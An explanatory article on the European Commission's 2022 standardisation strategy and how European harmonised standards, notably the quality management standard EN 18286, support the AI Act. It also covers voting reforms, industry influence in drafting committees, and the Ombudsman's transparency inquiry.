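# The EU's 2022 standardisation strategy and AI standards

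## How European standards support the AI Act, and what the 2022 strategy set out to change

The EU Strategy on Standardisation is a policy paper that the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted on 2 February 2022. It deals with technical standards, which are documents in which experts set down how to build, test or manage something, such as a Wi-Fi chip or a ski binding. The Commission wanted Europe's standards bodies to deliver faster and to follow public policy more closely, and it wanted more European influence over international standards. The paper matters for AI, though it seems to have little to do with it, because the Commission expects companies to show that they comply with much of the AI Act by following standards from the same system. The Commission had proposed the Act ten months before it adopted the strategy.

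The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), known as the Standardisation Regulation, sets the ground rules of that system. Its Article 2 defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised body adopts for repeated use. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested to help companies apply an EU law. Only three organisations, all private, may receive such a request: CEN, which covers most sectors; CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering; and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, support their work.

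### From Article 17 to the Official Journal

The AI Act puts its most detailed duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example in hiring, critical infrastructure or law enforcement. Articles 9 to 15 cover the system's risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, with fixed procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring its AI. The standard for Article 17, EN 18286, was the first AI Act standard to appear and has since gained legal effect.

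The work began with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the Commission asks for standards by a deadline. The organisation that receives one has a month to say whether it accepts. The Commission sent its first AI request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the AI Act was law, and they accepted. It replaced that request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), because the Act's final text had changed and the work was running late. The new decision lists ten areas, and quality management is the ninth. The quality management standard must cover every element of Article 17. It must also cover most of Article 11's requirements on technical documentation, for which the Commission requested no separate standard. The drafters must consider what this will cost small companies.

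Article 1 of that decision sets an oddly early deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision's own date. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of slides by the drafting committee's secretariat for national officials, gives August 2026 instead. The request itself runs until February 2027, so August 2026 is almost certainly the intended deadline.

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, and experts from more than 20 countries take part through their national standards bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC, part of JTC 21's job is to find international AI standards that Europe can adopt unchanged. For quality management, the obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within an organisation. The European Commission found it unsuitable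 because, according to its *General FAQ*, the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the Act.

In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre argued that existing international standards work mostly protects the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the people whom the AI affects. A company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still harm job applicants. The scientists thought some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 were worth reusing. They also warned that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a legal presumption, so the standard has to set requirements.

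Commission officials do not write the text, but several attend JTC 21's meetings as "European Counsellors". The AI Office, the unit that oversees the Act, tells the working groups during drafting whether the text meets the request.

The draft of EN 18286 entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. At that stage, national standards bodies and anyone else with an interest can comment. A separate formal vote normally follows. CEN and CENELEC said in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that AI drafts could skip this vote after a positive enquiry, with any comments held over for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. EN 18286 seems not to have skipped the formal vote, since its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists one closing on 11 June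 2026. Under a 2022 amendment to the Standardisation Regulation, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide to adopt a standard that the Commission has requested.

EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was then a European standard with no special legal force. Before giving it that force, the Commission had to assess it against the request and the Act. Each harmonised standard has an annex, Annex Z, that makes this assessment possible by matching the standard's clauses to provisions of the law and listing whatever the standard leaves out. If the standard meets the requirements, the Commission must publish a reference to it "without delay" in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission published the reference to EN 18286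 on 14 October 2026. The assessment took about three months, and the earlier stages, counted from the first request, took a little over three years.

Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it does not fully meet the law's requirements, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

Under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), authorities must presume that a high-risk system which follows a cited standard meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The 2024 wording attaches this presumption of conformity to Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contains Articles 9 to 15, but EN 18286 addresses Article 17, which is in Section 3. In 2026 the European Union added a passage to Article 40 on standards that serve the AI Act and other product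 laws together, and that passage does mention a presumption for both sections. So it is arguable how strict a presumption EN 18286 gives by itself. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) promises companies a "clearer route" to showing conformity with Article 17, a description that fits either reading.

### Voluntary standards that few firms will ignore

A provider may prove compliance without following EN 18286, but the Act's own wording is very general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Without a standard, a provider has to work out what is appropriate for its product and defend that judgement to an authority that may disagree. The European Commission explains that when a provider follows a cited standard, the authority has to show that the system does not conform. This is a large advantage for a small firm without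 a legal department, and large firms will want it too.

Nobody knows yet how much the advantage would help in a real dispute. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring from 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Until then, authorities have no high-risk duties to enforce for these systems.

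The AI Act also provides for cases where suitable standards are not available. Under the European Union's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024), the Commission may write technical rules itself, called common specifications, and a system that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. The Commission can do this only if it has requested a standard and the standards organisations have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or not adequately addressed fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal, and no such citation expected within a reasonable time. According to the Act's recitals, the Commission should take into account whether a delay is due to technical difficulty before it steps in, which is a real constraint for AI because nearly all of the subject is technically hard.

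Within the Commission, DG GROW, the department for the internal market and industry, manages the standardisation system as a whole, including the Standardisation Regulation, the yearly work programme and the 2022 strategy. The digital department and its AI Office are responsible for the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, signed the 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC. The AI Office can therefore tell JTC 21 that a draft on human oversight is too vague, but it works within rules on requests and voting that DG GROW manages.

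### The James Elliott judgment

Companies may ignore standards, and private bodies write them, but part of the reason for giving the Commission a say in how those bodies vote is that the EU's Court of Justice has treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law. The case, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), began as an Irish dispute between a builder and a supplier of stone aggregate, in which it mattered whether the stone met the standard. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret such a text. On 27 October 2016 the Court ruled that it could. Although a private organisation had written the standard, the Commission had initiated and supervised the work, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission had published its reference.

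The ruling left standards voluntary, but it means the Court can interpret a clause of EN 18286 as it would a clause of the Act. It also weakens the idea that a standard is simply its publisher's property. In March 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and in its 2025 request for AI standards the Commission warns that people may ask to see the resulting texts under the EU's rules on access to documents.

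In *An EU Strategy on Standardisation* (COM(2022) 31), the European Commission cites the *James Elliott* judgment to make a political argument that the three European standardisation organisations owe the public decent governance. It reasons that they hold a privilege, because only they may receive its requests for standards, and that the standards they produce count as EU law when courts interpret them.

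### What the Commission proposed in 2022

The ten-page strategy first credits the European system with producing more than 3,600 harmonised standards in thirty years. Its main complaint is that the system often fails to deliver standards for new technologies in time, and that private consortia, many of them led by industry from outside Europe, produce them first. The strategy gives no figures on how long either takes, so readers can't check this claim against it. The Commission also worries about other countries, which it says treat standards as industrial policy and have gained influence in the international committees while Europeans failed to coordinate.

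The 2022 strategy most sharply criticises voting inside the European standards organisations, "in particular in ETSI", where some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies that represent all stakeholders. This criticism does not fit the AI standards well, because the Commission addressed its AI request to CEN and CENELEC. The request mentions ETSI only as an organisation whose work the drafters should take into account.

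The Commission sorted its remedies into five lines of action:

1. Set priorities. The Commission named six urgent areas, promised a high-level forum to advise it on future ones, and undertook to review existing standards against its green and digital goals.
2. Change who decides. It proposed the amendment on voting the same day. It also asked the three organisations to propose, by the end of 2022, how they would modernise their own governance, and to consider free access to standards, and it announced an evaluation of the whole Standardisation Regulation. If progress was too slow, it would consider a wider revision, which it eventually proposed in October 2026.
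3. Act together abroad. Member states and national standards bodies would share information and coordinate their positions in the international standards organisations, and the EU would pay for standardisation projects in Africa and neighbouring countries.
4. Bring in research. A "Standardisation Booster" would help EU-funded researchers find out whether their results could feed into a standard.
5. Train people. Many of the experts who write standards are close to retirement, and the Commission found no formal education in the subject. It offered university days and teaching modules, which look modest next to the problem.

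The strategy planned an "excellence hub" and a Chief Standardisation Officer within the Commission to coordinate this work. The hub would pool expertise from across departments, EU agencies and research partnerships so that the Commission could anticipate needs and follow the international committees. The officer would steer the hub and check that standardisation work across the Commission served EU policy. When standards were late or the drafters could not agree, the hub would also supply the technical knowledge for common specifications. Being able to write these specifications itself gives the Commission a stronger bargaining position with the standards bodies, even if it never does so.

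### How little of it concerns AI

The six urgent areas were vaccine and medicine production, the recycling of critical raw materials, clean hydrogen, low-carbon cement, the certification of chips, and data standards. AI was not on the list, although JTC 21 had already existed for eight months. This is probably because the Commission used an analysis of Europe's strategic dependencies and input from industrial alliances to find areas where a missing standard could leave Europe dependent on others. AI standards would be needed for a different reason, to support a future law.

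The strategy and its press release make only a few passing references to AI. A footnote lists the draft AI Act, along with draft laws on batteries, machinery and hydrogen, as proposals that would let the European Commission adopt common specifications. The strategy names facial recognition, lithium batteries and digital twins (virtual models of physical things) as fields where other regions lead the international committees and promote technology that often conflicts with EU values. The section on skills lists AI, data protection and cybersecurity as subjects for which standards writers will need new knowledge. The Commission's press release, *New approach to enable global leadership of EU standards* (2022), quotes Margrethe Vestager, then executive vice-president for digital policy, on protecting data in artificial intelligence.

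The strategy affected AI standards through its general rules. The voting rule, for example, applied to EN 18286 as it would to a standard for cement. The Commission promised "clear targets" for every step of the work but set none in the text, so the strategy gives no target against which to judge the three years that EN 18286 took. The footnote on the AI Act matters most for the fallback, common specifications. Several laws and drafts already allowed these, each on its own terms, and the Commission wanted one common approach to when it could use them. Its two examples were late standards and a committee that could not reach consensus.

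## The Commission's case for more public control

The Commission bases its case for more public control on the legal effects of harmonised standards. On this view, if a privately written standard helps determine whether a hiring system is lawful, the people who approve the standard should answer to the public, and a company's size should not give it more say.

The argument is stronger for AI than for most products because some AI standards involve partly political questions. Engineers writing a standard on human oversight, for example, have to decide how much control a person should keep over a machine's decisions, whereas those writing one for ski bindings can measure the force at which a binding releases. The European Commission wrote in the 2022 strategy that standards now have to incorporate democratic values and social principles as well as technical components.

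The Commission also asked for a fairly small change. Companies could keep supplying experts and drafting text, and only the formal decisions would go to national standards bodies, which are supposed to consult consumers, workers and small firms before they vote. The Commission's evidence was weak, however, because it named no standard that had turned out worse because of who voted on it.

### Votes by turnover in ETSI

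CEN and CENELEC give one vote to each member country, so no company votes there. In ETSI, companies are members alongside government departments, universities and standards bodies. ETSI's directives of June 2022 based a member's votes on the number of units it had to pay towards the budget (ETSI, 2022). For companies, that number depended on their turnover from electronic communications. A firm with up to €135 million owed two units, and a firm with more than €8 billion owed 45. A subsidiary that was its group's only member had to count the whole group's worldwide turnover. National standards bodies paid a flat rate that started at one unit.

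In the strategy, the Commission complained about the imbalance in votes between standards bodies and large companies. If each of the 27 EU countries, plus Iceland and Norway, had sent one standards body paying the minimum, those bodies would have had 29 votes together, while a single large manufacturer would have had 45. Governments had more voting weight than standards bodies because they paid according to GDP, and a ministry from one of the largest economies also had 45 votes.

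ETSI used votes weighted by turnover to set policies and priorities for the EU market, and for general decisions about documents meant for EU regulatory use. But it used national votes for the final decision to adopt or withdraw a European standard, with 29 votes for Germany and 3 for Malta. A separate count of the votes from EU countries and their EFTA neighbours, such as Norway and Switzerland, decided whether the standard applied in those countries. The Commission therefore had a good point about how ETSI chose its priorities, but a much weaker one about the adoption of harmonised standards, where companies could only influence their country's position.

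### Foreign influence inside and outside Europe

ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank that criticised the strategy, thought the European Commission's main motive was a belief that the three European organisations favour multinationals from outside the EU. That is plausible, but the Commission's complaint about ETSI referred to "certain corporate interests" and did not mention nationality. Its remedy does not distinguish between companies by nationality either. A European telecoms company lost the same votes on requested standards as an American or Chinese one.

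In CEN and CENELEC, foreign influence can only mean the votes of other countries' standards bodies. Both organisations have five members from outside the European Economic Area (EEA), the countries that apply the EU's single market rules. These members are Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. Together they account for 27% of the total population used in CEN's weighted votes.

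The strategy raises a separate concern about rival powers' influence in ISO, IEC and ITU, the international organisations for general, electrotechnical and telecommunications standards. Changing who votes in ETSI or CEN does not affect votes in ISO.

The two worries overlap when Europe adopts an international text. One example is ISO/IEC 24970, an AI Act standard on the logging of events in AI systems. The international AI committee leads the work, and JTC 21 takes part in parallel. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to run for a JTC 21 task group, the standard is expected to support at least part of the Act's Article 12 on record-keeping. Countries outside Europe therefore help to write a text that may gain legal effect in the EU. The EEA's national bodies can still refuse to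 adopt it, and the Commission can refuse to cite it.

### The 2022 amendment clause by clause

The amendment has only two articles. In the first, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) changes Article 10 of the Standardisation Regulation, which deals with the Commission's requests. A new paragraph, 2a, says that only representatives of national standards bodies may take three kinds of decision about requested standards:

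- whether to accept or refuse the request;
- whether to accept new work items, meaning the separate projects needed to fulfil it;
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standards.

Others may still advise. The legislators kept the requirement that standards be "market-driven" and based on consensus, so the Commission gained no vote.

Under paragraph 1, the Commission may send requests only to an organisation that complies with paragraph 2a. There is no fine for breaking the rule, but ETSI would have lost its role in European lawmaking if it had kept its old system for these decisions.

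Recital 7 says that national bodies from outside the EEA, in candidate countries and some other countries with close ties to the EU, should remain in the decision-making bodies. But their participation should not stop the adoption of a requested standard that the EEA's national bodies support. A recital explains a law's purpose and does not create duties by itself. The Council had wanted to clarify the role of these countries, according to its announcement of the deal with Parliament, *Council and European Parliament agree on adapting EU standardisation rules*, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles. The recital only mentions non-EEA bodies blocking a standard. Paragraph 2a goes further, because if only EEA bodies may decide, non-EEA bodies cannot push a standard through against them either.

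The second article delayed the new rules until 9 July 2023, which gave the organisations about half a year to change their procedures. ETSI (2022) had welcomed a stronger role for national bodies in accepting or refusing requests, which is only one of the three reserved decisions. It added that this should not reduce international stakeholders' role in preparing standards.

ETSI then created a National Standardisation Bodies Group, made up of the standards bodies of EEA countries. According to ETSI's *Terms of Reference of the National Standardisation Bodies Group*, this group alone takes all three kinds of decision. Members of ETSI's board and standards organisations from other countries may join its discussions but cannot vote. ETSI's directives of September 2026 contain a separate procedure for European standards that are not written in response to a request (ETSI, 2026).

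### How CEN and CENELEC count votes

CEN and CENELEC chose to let every member keep voting on requested work but to count the votes twice, once for all members and once for EEA members only (CEN-CENELEC, *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480 and its impact*, 2023). If the two results differ, the EEA members' result decides the ballot.

According to the training slides in CEN-CENELEC's *Measures to comply with new EU Reg. 2022/2480 amending EU Reg. 1025/2012* (2023), the same bodies still take each decision. For JTC 21, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC accept the Commission's request, and the national members vote on the finished standards. The two organisations also did slightly more than the law requires by applying the double count to later changes to a standard's Annex Z. This is sensible, since such a change can alter the standard's legal effect.

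Part 2 of the CEN-CENELEC internal regulations (2026) sets the current thresholds. When CEN runs the vote, as it did for EN 18286, a standard needs the support of 55% of the members voting. The countries of the members in favour must also hold 65% of the population of all the countries voting. In the example below, JTC 21 has finished a standard on human oversight and all 34 members vote. The votes are invented, but the thresholds and populations are real.

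| Members voting against | Population in favour, all 34 members | Population in favour, 29 EEA members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Austria | 74.3% | 64.7% | Pending; EEA members decide |
| Germany, Türkiye, United Kingdom | 62.1% | 81.7% | Adopted |

In both cases about nine in ten members are in favour, so the result depends on population. When Germany, France and Austria object, countries with 467 million of CEN's 628 million people support the standard, well above the 65% threshold. Without the five outsiders, the supporting countries have 295 million of the remaining 456 million people, just under the threshold. If Austria changed sides, the standard would pass both counts.

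Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, a pending standard goes back for discussion. The technical committee has two weeks to look for a solution, and the matter then goes to the technical board within another two weeks. If the board cannot agree, its EEA members decide by weighted vote.

When Germany, Türkiye and the UK object, the standard fails if all members' votes are counted but passes easily if only EEA votes are, so CEN adopts it. EEA members then have to make it a national standard, as do any non-EEA members that voted for it, but Türkiye and the UK do not.

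The result also depends on which organisation runs the vote. CENELEC gives each country a fixed weight and requires 71% of the weighted votes, plus a simple majority of members. Under its weights, the standard that Germany, France and Austria opposed would get about 80% in the EEA count and pass.

The amendment changed less here than it seems to, because CEN and CENELEC had already largely solved the problem that recital 7 described. Until 2023, they counted the votes of all members first and, if a draft failed, counted those of the EEA members alone. They still do this for standards that the Commission has not requested. Türkiye and the UK therefore could not have blocked the standard in the second example even before the amendment. The amendment did change the result in the first example, where votes from outside the EEA would have carried a standard that lacked enough support within it.

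The draft of EN 18286 failed its public enquiry vote under the new rules. ETUC reported that when the enquiry closed in January 2026, the draft had fallen short on both the number of members in favour and the population they represented, and had drawn 1,288 comments. The result ruled out skipping the formal vote. ETUC did not report the EEA members' vote separately, but their approval alone would have been enough to pass the draft. The EEA vote must therefore have fallen short too, which means non-EEA members did not block the draft.

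### Who writes the text

The amendment changes who makes formal decisions but not how standards are drafted. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the standards. The committee's chair judges whether there is enough agreement to put a draft to a vote, and if there is doubt, the committee can decide by majority. Experts from outside the EEA take part in all this. The five-day meeting to deal with disputed comments on EN 18286 was planned for London in March 2026.

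The amendment also does not change who sits in national delegations. Each country sends one delegation to JTC 21, and its members of CEN and CENELEC choose the delegates. The amendment does not prevent an employee of an American company from joining the German delegation and helping to shape Germany's position. Germany's vote would still count as European in both totals. CEN-CENELEC require their members to take all affected interests properly into account. The amendment includes a recital in favour of balanced representation but adds no binding rule to secure it.

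Moving votes from companies to national standards bodies gives the public control only if those bodies represent the public well, and this is the largest gap in the Commission's case. In ETSI, the change at least removed a clear link between companies' turnover and their votes. CEN and CENELEC never had that link. Any influence companies had there came through the experts they could afford to send, and they can still send them.

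### Why the AI request went to CEN and CENELEC

The European Commission's sharpest criticism was of ETSI, but it is unclear whether that is why ETSI did not receive the AI request. In its 2025 decision, the Commission gave no reason for leaving ETSI out. Its only stated reason for choosing CEN and CENELEC was that they would be continuing the work they had begun under the 2023 request.

The amendment cannot be the legal reason. The Commission made its first AI request about seven weeks before the new voting rule applied, and ETSI had had its group of national bodies for about two years when the Commission made the second. JTC 21 had existed since 2021, which may be a sufficient explanation. The Commission's distrust of ETSI could also have played a part in 2023, 15 months after the strategy, but this is a guess based on the timing.

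### The high-level forum and its work on AI

The amendment covers decisions on standards that the Commission has already requested. The High-Level Forum on European Standardisation was meant to help at an earlier stage, when the Commission chooses its priorities. The Commission launched the forum in January 2023, according to CEN-CENELEC's *New reports and recommendations from several HLF workstreams are now available*. Thierry Breton, then commissioner for the internal market, chaired the first meeting. The forum's members are company executives, civil society groups, academics, standards organisations and member states, and the Commission planned to fill ten more seats through an open call, as it announced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First meeting of the High-Level Forum picks out strategic standardisation needs*. The forum only advises the Commission, which still decides what to request,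 and the standards organisations still decide whether to accept.

Much of the forum's work takes place in "workstreams", small groups that its members lead. *Selected proposals* (2023), a set of slides, lists the first 13. CENELEC led the AI workstream, with Ireland as co-leader, and CEN, ETUC and the industry association DigitalEurope joined them. Their tasks were almost entirely publicity: online meetings, workshops, podcasts, social media and, at Ireland's suggestion, a joint awareness campaign across the EU. The cement workstream had the more practical job of finding what was keeping low-carbon cement out of the standards and then updating them or writing a new one.

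For AI, a separate workstream on fundamental rights may have been the more useful idea. The consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC led it and planned a legal study of where legislation should end and standards begin. This question arises in almost every article of the AI Act on high-risk systems.

In September 2025 the Commission extended the forum's mandate by three years, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). By then the forum had 15 workstreams, one of which was still on AI. ETUC reported in February 2026 that the AI workstream had published its final report. The workstream had spread information about the AI Act, the Commission's request and JTC 21, and had tried to get more people involved in the drafting. That month, the officials and representatives who prepare the forum's meetings discussed its programme for 2026 to 2028, ahead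 of a full meeting planned for 19 March.

The forum had no easily identifiable effect on the AI standards. The workstream may have brought in some new experts, but ETUC reported the activities but not how many people joined as a result. The forum was never meant to write standards or settle disputes about them, so its effect on the texts was likely to be small.

The clearest attempts to speed up JTC 21 came from the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC. ETUC reported that in autumn 2025 the boards postponed new AI projects with no direct link to the Commission's request and asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups to finish six of its most delayed drafts.

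## The objections of civil society, scholars and the standards bodies

Consumer groups, trade unions and several scholars think the Commission did too little in 2022, because it gave the decisive votes to national standards bodies whose own committees are full of company staff. Industry thinks the Commission already interferes too much in a system that works. CEN and CENELEC say they have been unusually open about their work on AI.

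### Company staff in national committees

The consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC made the first complaint in *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024), six months after the new voting rule took effect. They acknowledged that national bodies now decide on requested standards, but said that most of the people drafting the standards still came from industry. They distinguished between a right to attend and a real chance to influence the text. Depending on the country, a consumer group may have to pay to join a national committee, and it also needs someone with the time and expertise to follow the work.

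In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published figures for the few national AI committees that name their members. *Bias baked in* reported that industry had more than half the members of the French committee, and civil society had 4%. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry, and in Britain, two of 89 came from civil society. These committees decide how their country will vote, so the 2022 amendment passed the decision to groups in which companies already had a majority.

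A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert told the Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced much the same opinion, and all turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, had seen experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed, which limits what an employer can gain from the post, but often helps to form that position.

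### 143 names from LinkedIn

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own list of 143 people. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people whom others had clearly described as members and a few from sources such as speaker profiles.

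| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The widely reported figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies. Without the consultants, companies fall well short of a majority. Outsiders do not know whom the consultants represent. More than half of the company employees worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American firms, and roughly as many members came from civil society. Euronews (2025) reported at least three members from Google, but the Observatory had found one current Google employee and two people who had recently worked there.

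The Observatory saw no reason to think that some members were more likely than others to advertise their role, but a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act, unlike a civil servant, gains from being seen on the committee.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (8 January 2025), the European Commission put the membership at more than 200, so the Observatory's list omitted more than a quarter of the experts. The Commission accepted that industry had the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that clearly more experts represented consumers, workers and fundamental rights here than in the work on other product safety laws.

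Thirteen months later, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, citing a questionnaire from March 2025. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, because some "independents" could be self-employed consultants, whom the Observatory might have counted with the consultancies. But the Commission gave neither the number of replies nor a breakdown, so its figure is harder to check than one from LinkedIn.

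Neither count shows who shaped the text, because one person may attend every meeting and draft whole clauses while another never turns up. An officer on one national committee told the Observatory that about twenty people followed the work there and at most five wrote anything.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence of influence. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, American interests and large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt the standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text also became editor of the European project. JTC 21 nevertheless agreed to review the standard line by line and depart from it where the AI Act required, and the result was EN 18286.

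The companies lost on the main point, although the Observatory says the argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Civil society was only partly responsible for their defeat, because the Commission had itself found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. Small Business Standards, an association for small firms, leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard, which may also have helped.

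### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the working group's minutes. The Commission replied that it did not hold them. Its officials can open a membership list on the standards bodies' online platform, but the list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

The Observatory complained in July to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents, and secure a better balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

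Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how far to protect safety and fundamental rights. She also questioned the Commission's statement in its January reply that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. In *James Elliott*, the Court had said that the Commission monitored that work in detail.

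The Commission now accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and the final assessment. Seven of its officials, five of them from the AI Office, were registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

However, it refused to open up the drafting. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the Court's 2024 ruling on disclosure does not cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected the expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest and would therefore exclude any company that provides AI systems.

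This is a good argument against excluding people with a conflict, but not against naming their employers, since disclosure would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. The standards bodies earn money by selling standards, and it is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce their sales.

Anjinho was not satisfied either. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

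According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the decision of 25 November found no maladministration by the Commission. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed their standards properly before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions. The headline of her announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions only the request for more transparency. By then EN 18286 had been in legal effect for six weeks, and there was still no official public record of whom its drafters worked for.

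### Taking political questions away from the standards bodies

Some critics think private bodies should not decide questions of fundamental rights at all, so publishing attendees' names would not satisfy them. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) doubted that standards bodies have the expertise or the legitimacy to interpret these rights. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that detailed technical rules have some advantage over an even more complex law, but that decisions about fundamental rights should not be given to private organisations.

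ANEC and BEUC want to write limits on harmonised standards into the 2012 Standardisation Regulation. Under their proposal, these standards could not define or legally interpret ethical values or the rights in the EU Charter, and they could not cover religion, ideology or matters that belong to employers and unions. A law that relies on standards would have to define its requirements precisely. The regulation already contains this requirement, but only in a recital, and ANEC and BEUC would make it binding. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, would review each proposal for such a law before publication.

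They would also create a Standardisation Scrutiny Board inside the Commission, with lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. The board would examine finished drafts and how the drafters had worked, and it could give a bad assessment if one company had too much influence on the discussion. The Commission would publish the assessments.

The scrutiny board looks workable, since the Commission already assesses the AI standards with its own staff. The ban on interpreting rights is harder to apply. ANEC and BEUC concede that technical and legal matters can be hard to tell apart. If the Commission read the ban strictly, it could hardly request a standard on bias, and Parliament and the Council would then have to define bias in the law for hiring, credit and policing.

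Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, both know the AI standards work from the inside. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they propose dividing it into two tracks. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would keep standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. For the rest, the Commission would preside over a more open process for writing common specifications. These would cover cases where a provider's interests conflict directly with other people's, or where protecting those people is politically controversial.

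Yeung and Shaw propose making common specifications the normal route for much of the AI Act, rather than a fallback. They cite JTC 21's standards for high-risk AI as a good example of work that needs the more open process. They leave the exact criteria and procedures for further study, which is a large gap, because companies would fight over which process applied to a subject. The Commission would also need more people who can write technical rules. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications on AI and might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards.

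### Industry's defence of consensus

DIGITALEUROPE's *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe’s standardisation system* (2024) presents the technology industry's opposing view. The association argues that companies send experts when they see a need for a standard, and that those experts know what is technically possible. Agreement among competitors, small firms and public interest groups takes time, it argues, but produces a text that all of them can use. It considers three years a normal time to develop a standard, and EN 18286 took about that long. It sees no need to change the Standardisation Regulation and attributes the delays to checks that the Commission introduced after *James Elliott*.

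CEN and CENELEC made a narrower defence in a statement attached to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. They pointed to the public enquiry and said they had gone beyond their usual practice for AI, with a JTC 21 website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter.

DIGITALEUROPE wants the Commission to presume that a standard satisfies the law once the national bodies have voted for it. Officials who disliked the content could report their concerns to national experts and the European Parliament, but if nobody formally objected within three months, the Commission would have to cite the standard. In the 2022 amendment, the Commission wanted national votes as a check on companies, whereas DIGITALEUROPE would use them as a reason for the Commission to skip its own check of the standard.

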